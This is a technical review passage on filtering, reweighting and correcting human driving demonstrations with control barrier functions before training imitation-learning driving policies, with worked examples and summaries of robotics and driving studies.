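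An engineer can first count the clips of each scenario before and after filtering. If 300 of 500 merge and cut-in clips remain, giving each a weight of 500/300, or 1.67, can restore the original proportions. Reweighting does not bring back the variety lost with the deleted clips. The remaining clips may also be the easy ones, in which the driver had a large gap to merge into. Weighting those more heavily would not teach the policy to merge in heavy traffic, so the engineer may need to correct some of the flagged clips or collect new ones.

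In *SAFER*'s original data, only 2,896 of the 21,287 collisions analysed involved a pedestrian. To address this gap, the team added 6.5 million time steps, including scenes in which pedestrians stepped into the road, and retrained the system. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 km. Collisions with vehicles also fell, from 20.6 to 16.0, so some of the benefit may have come from having more data of any kind. The retrained system was also more cautious. It got stuck in 11.0% of runs, up from 6.6%, and its overall driving score did not improve significantly.

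### Reweighting by residual

Reweighting keeps every sample but reduces the influence of those that fail. One possible weight is

w(k) = exp(−max(0, −r(k))/s),

where s sets how quickly the weight falls. Passing steps all have a weight of 1. This matters because a large positive residual can mean only that the gap is opening quickly, which is no reason to favour the sample. For the four-step example log, whose second step had a residual of −0.65, s = 0.5 gives weights of 1, 0.27, 1 and 1. A residual of −0.05, which could easily be noise, still gets a weight of 0.90. For a policy that predicts a path, the lowest residual along the path can set the weight.

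Reweighting works poorly when the fault is common. Suppose 100 drivers approach a queue in the same state. Ninety brake at 1 m/s² and fail the barrier check, and ten brake at 4 m/s² and pass. A policy trained with squared error learns the average, 1.3 m/s². Giving the failing drivers a weight of 0.27 raises this to about 1.9 m/s², while deleting them raises it to 4 m/s². If all 100 drivers brake at 1 m/s², reducing their weights equally leaves the learned action at 1 m/s².

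Residual weights can also counteract efforts to balance the data. *DRIFT* (2026), a motion planner, gives more weight to short paths, which are typical of slow or congested driving, but residual weights would reduce the influence of many of the same scenes. Rescaling the weights to average 1 within each scenario type preserves the balance between scenarios while still favouring the better drivers in each.

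### Correcting the recorded action

Correction replaces the recorded action u_rec with the nearest one that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_rec‖² over permitted actions u, subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x).

Correcting a flagged action applies the runtime filter's calculation to a log, so it needs a vehicle model f and an assumption about how other road users move. In the opening example, where the driver braked at 2 m/s² instead of the required 4 m/s², the corrected label is 4 m/s². This label is the nearest acceptable action, which usually lies exactly on the limit, where a small error by the trained policy can violate the condition. Requiring a small positive residual leaves some room for error.

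Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, used this kind of relabelling for a wheeled robot. Their teacher is a CBF filter that uses a simulator's obstacle positions, which the real robot lacks. At each recorded state, the teacher computes the safe action nearest to the one a navigation policy proposed. A student network learns to predict this action from three camera frames, the robot's speed and the proposed action.

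In simulation, averaged over three policies and three scenes, the student raised the share of collision-free runs from 53.0% to 86.1%, compared with 91.5% for the teacher. The student also slowed the robot, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 4.1% to 12.1%. The experiment shows that a network can learn such labels from images, but it does not show how well a cloned driving policy would perform, because the student corrects another policy's actions and does not plan a route.

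The teacher can also label actions that nobody took. Yoo and colleagues added random changes to the recorded actions and had the teacher correct each result, which increased the data for each scene from about 1.5 million to 12 million samples. The extra labels raised the collision-free share from 83.9% to 86.1% for students trained on combined recordings from all three navigation policies, but lowered it from 83.6% to 81.6% for students trained on one policy's recordings.

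In the study, the teacher reacted only to obstacles that had appeared in the student's recent images. This matters for driving logs because if a corrected label makes a car brake for a cyclist its cameras could not see, the policy has no way to learn when to brake. The team also discarded samples for which the optimisation did not reach a solution. This avoids meaningless labels, but it also removes some of the most dangerous states, those in which no action satisfies the condition. Labelling these states with the best available action, such as full braking when a car can no longer stop in time or steer around an obstacle, would keep them in the data.

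### Why a corrected action does not fit the rest of the clip

Changing an action makes the later recorded states inconsistent with it. If the driver had braked at 4 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² for one second, the car would have been 2 m/s slower and 1 metre further back. After three seconds of the harder braking, the differences would be 6 m/s and 9 metres. The later camera images would no longer match the car's position, and the driver behind might have reacted differently.

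A policy that predicts one action at a time can still learn from each corrected frame separately, because each frame pairs a real observation with a better action. But a policy that predicts a path needs a new path starting from each corrected frame.

*SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) constructs corrected paths for flagged samples. It flags a sample if the time to collision falls below 2 seconds at any point in the next 4 seconds. This flagged about 35,000 of the 103,000 training samples in NAVSIM, a benchmark based on real driving, so deleting them would have removed about a third of the data. For each flagged sample, it generates several speed profiles along the centre of the lane and keeps the one with the best planning score. Because it changes only the speed along the centreline, it can't produce a swerve around an obstacle.

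Training on the new paths, with the unsafe originals as examples to correct, raised the benchmark's overall score from 87.8 to 88.3. The time-to-collision component rose from 95.2 to 98.4, while the progress component fell from 81.1 to 80.4. These results are somewhat biased in the method's favour, because the same planning score was used to select the new paths and grade the policy.

Corrected paths can also come from other human driving. *RefineDrive* (2026) searches a library of recorded human paths for the smallest change that makes a trained policy's failed path safe. It retests each candidate in the scene where the policy failed, since a path that was safe in one scene may cause a collision in another. A filter that takes corrected paths from the rest of an archive needs the same check.

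### Adding a barrier term to the loss

An engineer can also leave the recorded action alone and add a penalty for unsafe output:

loss = imitation error + λ·max(0, −r),

where r is the residual that the policy's own action would produce and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Meng and colleagues use the same penalty on falling scores to train their safety score.

The penalty conflicts with imitating the recorded action. Suppose the driver braked at 2 m/s², the condition requires 4 m/s², and the penalty is λ times the missing braking. With squared imitation error, the total loss is lowest when the policy brakes at 2 + λ/2, up to a maximum of 4. At λ = 1 the policy brakes at only 2.5 m/s², and it meets the condition only if λ is at least 4. Correcting the label avoids this conflict because the policy no longer imitates the unsafe action.

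What the term penalises matters as much as its strength. The 2021 highway study adds a penalty of 1,000·ln(1 + eᶻ) for each of three points that shape the planned path, where z is how far the point lies beyond the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. With distances in metres, a point 5 metres short of that vehicle adds 6.7 to the loss. A point 12.5 metres short, which is a half-second gap at 25 m/s, adds only 0.004, so the term discourages collisions but has little effect on tailgating.

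In simulation, a policy trained by ordinary behaviour cloning drifted out of its lane within a few seconds. The policy trained with the barrier terms, which also covered the lane edges, stayed in its lane, but it still broke a safety limit in three of the artificial test scenes. The vehicle ahead was slow in those scenes, so the time to collision was short from the start.

### Learning from failed laps

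*A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) starts from demonstrations that include failures. It adds −λ·log p to the imitation loss, where p is the estimated probability that the policy's action leads to a safe state. Ordinary imitation penalizes braking slightly too much and slightly too little equally, while the added term penalizes the more dangerous error more heavily.

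To estimate p, they first label every state from a successful lap as safe. They do not label every state from a failed lap as unsafe, because a failed lap also contains plenty of normal driving. If a state from a failed lap lies between nearby states from successful laps, they leave it out of the unsafe examples. This trims the data automatically, without a barrier function.

In a simulated race with camera input, the resulting policy completed 50 laps in a row within 80 rounds of training, while the version without the safety term never completed more than 10. The policy with the safety term was slower than the expert, averaging 5.67 seconds per lap against 4.81. The researchers stopped training when test performance peaked, which makes the result look better, but they also report fewer failures in repeated runs. Like DAgger, their method needs access to an expert during training. The labelling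 rule needs only the recordings, but it would label tailgating as safe if the drive ended without a crash.

### Using unsafe driving as a negative example

A negative example shows the policy a path to avoid. Meng and colleagues used a small simulated racing car to test how many negative examples are needed. They trained the policy to copy only safe driving, and trained a separate safety score on both safe and unsafe clips. Without any unsafe clips, every test run ended in a collision. Using 5% of the unsafe clips cut the collision rate to 5.5%, and using all of them cut it to 0.8%. The researchers also used the safety score to correct the policy's actions while the car drove, so the experiment supports keeping some failures for a runtime filter more than it supports training a policy on them.

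Other methods create negatives near the expert's path. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search a library of 16,000 paths for those whose average distance from the expert's path is between 0.3 and 1 metre but whose safety score is zero. The loss pushes the policy's path away from a negative whenever the distance between them is less than 0.9 times the negative's distance from the expert's path. The expert's path is always outside that range, so this loss does not conflict with imitating the expert exactly.

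On a set of difficult scenes, the method raised the planning score from 37.7 to 40.4, compared with 38.2 for extra training without negatives. The team tuned the method on the same scenes because the benchmark has no separate validation set. In a different simulator, the overall score rose from 27.2 to 30.6, but all the gain came from easy scenes, and the score for the hardest scenes fell from 12.6 to 10.8.

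*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) uses a ranking instead. Its planner must give every sampled path a higher cost than the expert's path, with a larger gap if the sampled path hits something or leaves the road. An unsafe path can therefore have a high cost even if it is close to the expert's.

Both methods assume the expert's path is good. If the expert was tailgating, the loss would still pull the policy towards that path. Screening has to come first, so that the filter can use the flagged path as the negative example and a corrected path as the target.

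### Choosing a treatment

The table assumes that the engineer has already ruled out false alarms.

| Flaw | Suggested treatment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Late braking followed by a safe stop | Mask the approach from one reaction time before the first failure and keep the recovery | Long predicted paths still contain the mistake |
| Tailgating throughout the clip | Replan the path with a longer gap, or delete the clip if similar scenes remain | Reweighting has little effect if most drivers tailgate |
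| Another driver cuts in and the driver responds slowly | Keep the cut-in and correct the response | Deletion removes examples of cut-ins |
| Driver merges into too small a gap | Replan the merge, or delete it and collect safer ones | The remaining merges may all be easy |
| Emergency braking when a crash is already unavoidable | Mask the approach and keep the braking | A failed optimisation may discard the sample |
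| Mild failure close to the noise level | Reduce the weight | The policy still learns some of the fault |
| Collision or road departure | Mask the actions that led to it and use the path as a negative example | The policy needs a safe target for the same scene |
| Running a red light | Delete the crossing, or replan a stop if the signal label is reliable | Faulty labels remove lawful driving |

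## Whether a policy trained on filtered data drives more safely

After an engineer has deleted, trimmed or corrected every flagged stretch, the remaining demonstrations satisfy the barrier condition, but a policy trained on them may not. Rerunning the filter is enough to check the demonstrations, because they are a fixed list of recorded steps. The policy has to satisfy the condition at every step while it drives, including in states that nobody recorded.

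### How safe examples can produce an unsafe policy

A cloned policy does not reproduce its examples exactly. In the opening example, the condition requires braking at 4 m/s² or harder, so a driver who brakes at 4.2 m/s² passes. A policy that learns to brake at 3.9 m/s² in the same state has an imitation error of only 0.3 m/s² but fails the condition.

A policy that predicts a whole path can be unsafe even if it learns the exact average of safe examples. Suppose half the drivers pass a stopped van on the left and half on the right, all with plenty of room. A network trained with squared error learns the average path, which runs into the van. Policies that can represent several distinct paths avoid this fault.

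Covariate shift then magnifies small errors. A policy might make a serious mistake on one step in 1,000 and, in the worst case, never return to familiar states. At ten steps per second, it would spend on average about 9% of a 20-second drive, and about 25% of a one-minute drive, in unfamiliar states that the filter never tested.

Even a policy that copies the drivers perfectly can reach states that the demonstrations don't cover. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) separates the distribution shift caused by the policy's own errors from the shift caused by outside disturbances and an imperfect vehicle model. If the policy's car responds to the brakes 0.2 seconds later than the recorded cars did, it travels 4 metres further at 20 m/s before slowing down, whether or not the demonstrations were screened.

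### A guarantee for copies of a robustly safe expert

Under strict conditions, safety does carry over from an expert to its copy. Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, prove this for an expert that satisfies the barrier inequality with room to spare:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) + φ·G(x)² + p + q·‖u‖.

Here G(x) measures how strongly the action affects ḣ, and φ, p and q are positive constants that set the size of the margin. The theorem also places three conditions on the data and the trained policy:

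- Every point on the boundary of the safe set lies within a distance r₁ of a demonstrated state.
- At every demonstrated state, the policy's action differs from the expert's by at most M.
- Within a distance r₂ of the boundary, the policy's action changes by at most L per unit of distance between states.

If φ, p and q are large enough, the system may leave the safe set, but it always stays in the slightly larger set

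h(x) ≥ α⁻¹(−e²/(2φ)), where e = L·(r₁ + r₂) + M.

The proof compares any state near the boundary with the closest demonstrated state. The policy's action differs from the expert's action there by at most e, which can lower ḣ by at most G·e. The terms p and q·‖u‖ cover the other differences between the two states. This leaves φG² − Ge, which is at least −e²/(4φ) for any G, so the theorem's looser bound of −e²/(2φ) also holds. The score therefore stops falling once α(h) reaches −e²/(2φ).

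With α(h) = κh, κ = 1 per second and φ = 0.5 (in metres and seconds), the shortfall is at most 1 metre when the total error e is 1 m/s². Halving the error reduces this bound to 0.25 metres, because the bound is proportional to the square of the error.

This margin requires harder braking. For the braking-distance score, G is v/b, so at 20 m/s the φ term alone raises the required braking in the opening example from 4 to 5.25 m/s². On the boundary, the required braking would be 9.25 m/s², which exceeds the car's limit of 8. The theorem sets no limit on actions, so an engineer would have to build the score with a braking rate below the car's maximum. With b = 6 m/s² in the score, the required braking on the boundary is about 7.7 m/s² before adding p and q.

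The theorem holds even if the policy departs from the expert's path. Accumulated errors may take the vehicle to a different part of the safe set, but it can leave the set only by crossing the boundary, where the expert has demonstrated what to do.

Cosner and colleagues tested the result in simulation with a network that steered a simplified car around a track from camera images. They trained it on expert actions sampled along the boundary. Its three-second test drives often differed clearly from the expert's, but they stayed safe, with a score that never fell below 0.030. The track was fixed and had no other vehicles. The researchers also say their margin constants were probably much smaller than the proof requires, so the proof does not certify the policy as safe.

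### Where a filtered human log falls short

The coverage condition is the hardest to meet because the theorem requires good examples all along the boundary of the safe set, and many of the steps a filter removes lie near that boundary. The number of examples required also grows quickly with the number of cars. For car-following, one example for each combination of the two cars' speeds, from 0 to 30 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, takes 961 examples. Adding a third car with 50 possible gaps and 31 possible speeds raises this to about 1.5 million.

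The theorem also assumes a single expert who always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose two recorded drivers in identical states brake at 5 and 8 m/s², and both demonstrations pass the filter. Any policy that outputs a single action must differ from at least one of them by at least 1.5 m/s², so M is at least 1.5. With the constants above, the permitted shortfall is then at least 2.25 metres, no matter how long the policy is trained.

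A driver can pass the ordinary test without leaving the required margin. An engineer can partly fix this by requiring a positive residual. Measuring M, the largest error at any demonstrated state, is harder because training usually minimises the average error, which can be low even when the error is large in the few states next to the boundary.

The smoothness condition applies to the sensors as well as the network. When a car emerges from behind a lorry, the camera image changes abruptly although the vehicles have barely moved, and a policy that starts braking at that moment has a very large L. Finally, the theorem requires a valid barrier function for known dynamics, and a heuristic score is not a valid barrier function.

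A planning program that uses a robust barrier condition could meet more of these requirements, because it acts consistently and an engineer can start it in simulation from any state on the boundary. The theorem therefore supports training on purpose-built demonstrations much more than screening human driving.

### The closest experiment on filtered demonstrations

No published study appears to have screened driving demonstrations with a CBF condition before training and compared the resulting policies. The experiments below are therefore only indirect evidence on whether this kind of screening produces a safer policy.

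Teams filter driving data for other reasons. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving challenge in which the policy controls a simulated car, removed duplicated drives and clips with faulty maps, object boxes that no camera image supported, or cars leaving the drivable area. A clip of steady tailgating could pass all these checks. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) trained its policy on both safe and unsafe demonstrations to test how well a runtime filter could correct the policy.

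The closest comparison is in Cao and Borrelli (2026), *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*. Their expert was a planning controller that drove a small simulated race car quickly but often left the permitted track. They cloned it with and without a safety filter on its actions. The filter accepts an action if the car could then steer back to the centre of the track while braking, without leaving it during a 15-step prediction. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest acceptable action among 57 candidates. All the cloned policies then drove without a filter.

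| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 (25.8%) | 5.171 s |
| Expert with the filter running | None | 5.219 s |
| Copy of the unfiltered expert | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Copy of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Copy with extra safety training | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

Copying the filtered expert cut the violation rate by more than half and made laps about 1% slower. But the filtered expert never violated the limits, so copying introduced all 24 violations. Cao and Borrelli conclude that "safe labels alone do not give a safe policy". One reason they give is that when a network can't fit the corrected actions exactly, ordinary training does not distinguish between errors on the safe side and errors on the unsafe side.

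The extra safety training in the last row alternates one step of imitation with up to eight steps that pull the policy's own actions towards the nearest safe ones. To find out why it helped, the researchers saved the final datasets from several runs and trained new policies on them by plain behaviour cloning. These policies had violations in 13 of 360 episodes when the datasets came from runs with safety training, and in 110 of 360 when they came from runs without it. The network and training method were the same, so the choice of data alone changed the violation rate more than eightfold.

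This result supports the idea that better data can make a cloned policy safer, but it does not show that deleting bad clips would do so. The datasets came from DAgger, which can't be used with a fixed archive of human driving. The filter also replaced actions instead of removing examples, and the track had no traffic.

### Removing harmful samples from a safety predictor

In *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, Li, Li and Chen (2026) removed training samples and tested the effect on collisions, but the samples were not driving demonstrations. They trained a predictor that adjusts a runtime CBF filter on a simulated wheeled robot. The filter's two decay parameters determine how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle. For each candidate pair, the predictor estimates a "safety loss", which rises as the barrier margin shrinks. The controller then uses the least cautious pair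 that the predictions and their uncertainty allow.

Each sample records a simulated situation, a pair of parameters and the resulting loss. Of the 1,500 samples, 236 ended in a collision or with the robot stuck. To find harmful samples, the researchers compute an influence score from versions of the network saved during training:

sᵢ = Σ_c η_c·(g_{i,c} · ḡ_c).

The sum runs over ten saved versions c, and η_c is the learning rate. The vector g_{i,c} is the gradient of the loss for sample i, which shows how training on that sample would change the network. The vector ḡ_c is the average gradient for 68 high-risk test samples. A final score weights this influence by 0.7 and a measure of how strongly each sample affects its own prediction by 0.3. The researchers removed the 10% of samples with the highest final scores and retrained the predictor.

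The root-mean-square prediction error fell by about 36%, from 4.39 to 2.83. In a simulation with 16 obstacles, the robot collided three times when it used the original predictor and not at all when it used the retrained one. In 20 runs with a single obstacle, the two predictors behaved identically.

The paper also links prediction error to safety. Suppose that a controller with perfect predictions always satisfies the barrier inequality with a margin of at least δ. The controller with learned predictions is then safe if its largest prediction error ε satisfies

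ε ≤ δ/(L₁·L₂),

where L₁ limits how much the margin can change with the parameters, and L₂ limits how much the chosen parameters can change with the predictions. With the paper's values of 3.8 and 1.41, each unit of error uses up about 5.4 units of margin. Removing the samples reduced the margin needed for the guarantee from 78.3 to 47.7, or 39%. The result remains conditional, because the paper does not show that the controller with perfect predictions has a margin of 47.7.

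An easier test set may account for some or all of the drop in error. The original predictor trained on 1,050 samples, 70% of 1,500. Removing 10% of those leaves 945, but the retrained predictor used only 661, which is 70% of 945. This suggests that the researchers split the reduced dataset into training and test sets again, so the new test set may have lost difficult samples too.

The influence score, as printed, also has the wrong sign for finding harmful samples. Training moves a network against the gradient, so a positive score means learning from the sample reduced the error on the high-risk cases. Li and colleagues treat positive scores as harmful and report that 80.8% of the samples have one. Unless their code uses the opposite sign, this part of the final score made useful samples more likely to be removed.

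The collision result comes from a single obstacle layout, and the study had no control in which the same number of samples was removed at random. Even a solid result would apply to a predictor inside a controller that still enforces a barrier condition at every step, whereas a cloned policy has no such controller to correct its mistakes.

### Barriers during training and at runtime

*CBF-RL* shows that a policy can learn to avoid obstacles well enough to run without a filter, though the policy learns by reinforcement learning rather than from demonstrations. During training, a CBF filter corrects the policy's unsafe actions, and an extra reward term penalises the policy for proposing them. The study trained policies with the filter only, the penalty only, both, or neither, then tested each policy in 1,000 random two-dimensional obstacle courses.

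| Used in training | Success without a runtime filter | Success with one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| Reward only | 91.9% | Not tested |
| Filter only | 38.7% | 98.8% |
| Neither | 51.4% | Not tested |

The reward accounts for nearly all of the benefit when no filter runs at test time. Policies trained with only the filter did worse than policies trained with neither, probably because the filter had always corrected their mistakes before they led to a collision. Training with both the filter and the reward was more useful when the robot's movements were noisy, with a success rate of 91.7% compared with 87.6% for the reward alone.

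Filtering the data resembles the filter-only case in that the policy is exposed to safe behaviour but gets no signal about its own unsafe proposals. The comparison is loose, because behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the safe action, whereas the runtime filter changed the action after the policy had chosen it. The result is still a reason to test a policy without a runtime filter, since the filter-only policies looked almost as good as the best when one was running.

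Runtime correction has stronger evidence in traffic. Ku and Lyu used all 68 scenes from a standard test set in which a planner trained on nuPlan's human driving had crashed. PC-Diffuser adjusts the speed along the planned path to satisfy a barrier condition, but doesn't change the steering. The planner builds its path by gradually removing noise from a random one, and PC-Diffuser makes a correction after each stage.

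The collision rate on the selected scenes fell from 100% to 10.29% (7 of 68). Choosing scenes where the planner had failed favours any change to it, but five other safety methods still had collision rates of 74% to 89%, so selection explains little of the difference. On the full test set, the overall driving score rose from 0.83 to 0.88. Correcting only the finished path gave a collision rate of 16.91%. The full method takes five times as long as the original planner and produces only two plans per second.

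The system's safety proof assumes that the car can stop instantly and does not account for the movement of other vehicles, so the barrier is not certified for real traffic. The experiment still shows that a barrier condition can prevent many crashes by a planner trained on human driving data, but it does not show whether screening that data before training would have prevented the same crashes.

If a data filter leaves only smooth, uneventful driving, the trained policy might cope badly when a runtime filter corrects it. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a study of robots that act on camera images and written instructions, points out that a runtime filter can push a policy into states its demonstrations do not cover. It proposes using a fixed budget for varied ways of completing a task instead of repeating the usual one. Keeping only uneventful driving would reduce that variety.

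### Designing the missing comparison

A direct test would train the same policy on different versions of one archive, for the same number of steps each time. One version would be the complete archive, and each of the others would omit the same share of samples, for example 5%. For the two CBF filters, the engineer would keep the decay rate fixed and adjust the limit on the summed violation until each filter removed that share.

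| Training data | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Complete archive | Driving without any screening |
| Random removal | The effect of having less data |
| Random removal with matched scenarios | The effect of losing difficult scenes, such as merges |
| Time-to-collision filter | The value of a simple safety threshold |
| Distance-based CBF filter | The value of testing how fast a simple score falls |
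| Braking-distance CBF filter | The value of accounting for stopping distance |

Comparing the filter with random removal is essential because *CUPID* found that plausible quality measures can do worse than chance. The matched version removes clips at random but takes as many from each scenario type as the braking-distance filter does. If the filter does no better than matched removal, any apparent benefit came from changing the mix of scenes, not from identifying bad driving.

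The trained policies should then drive in simulation, where their actions affect what happens next. The main results would be collisions per kilometre, near misses and progress along the route. Progress matters because a policy can avoid collisions by driving slowly or not merging. Near misses are harder to define fairly, because if the engineer counts them with the braking-distance score, the policy trained on data filtered by that score has an advantage.

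One way to detect small safety margins is to have the simulator brake the vehicle ahead at 8 m/s² at random moments and record whether the policy's car hits it. A policy that tailgates will crash more often, regardless of which score the filter used. Other tests should start with the car already too close to the vehicle ahead, to check whether screening has removed the examples of recovery.

Some simulated crashes are poor evidence of how safely a policy drives. Ku and Lyu report that simulated vehicles sometimes closed in on their car from all sides and made a collision unavoidable. Excluding scenes in which no reference planner can avoid a crash would reduce this problem. *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* also warns that a policy trained on real driving may meet very different states in a simulator. Since every policy would be tested in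 the same simulator, differences in crash rates between policies would be more reliable than the absolute rates.

The test needs many scenes and repeated training. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 5% to 2.5% requires about 900 independent scenes per policy. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% requires about 6,700. Training is also partly random. For one method in the experiment by Cao and Borrelli, six training runs with identical settings produced between 8 and 73 violations in 120 episodes. Ten runs for each version of the data, or 60 in total, would be a reasonable minimum.

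A preliminary experiment could use a simulated archive with a known share of unsafe clips, produced by planners that tailgate or brake late. The engineer could then add to the comparison a policy trained with exactly those clips removed. If removing them made no difference, a better filter would not help. If removing them helped but the CBF filters did not, the problem would be in the score or the threshold. Repeating the comparison on human driving would show whether the benefit persists with noisy measurements and ambiguous behaviour.

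Finally, each policy should repeat the tests with the same runtime filter switched on. This would show whether screening the data still reduces collisions when a filter corrects the policy, and how often the filter has to intervene. Even if the collision rates were equal, screening would still have been useful if the policy trained on screened data needed far fewer corrections.
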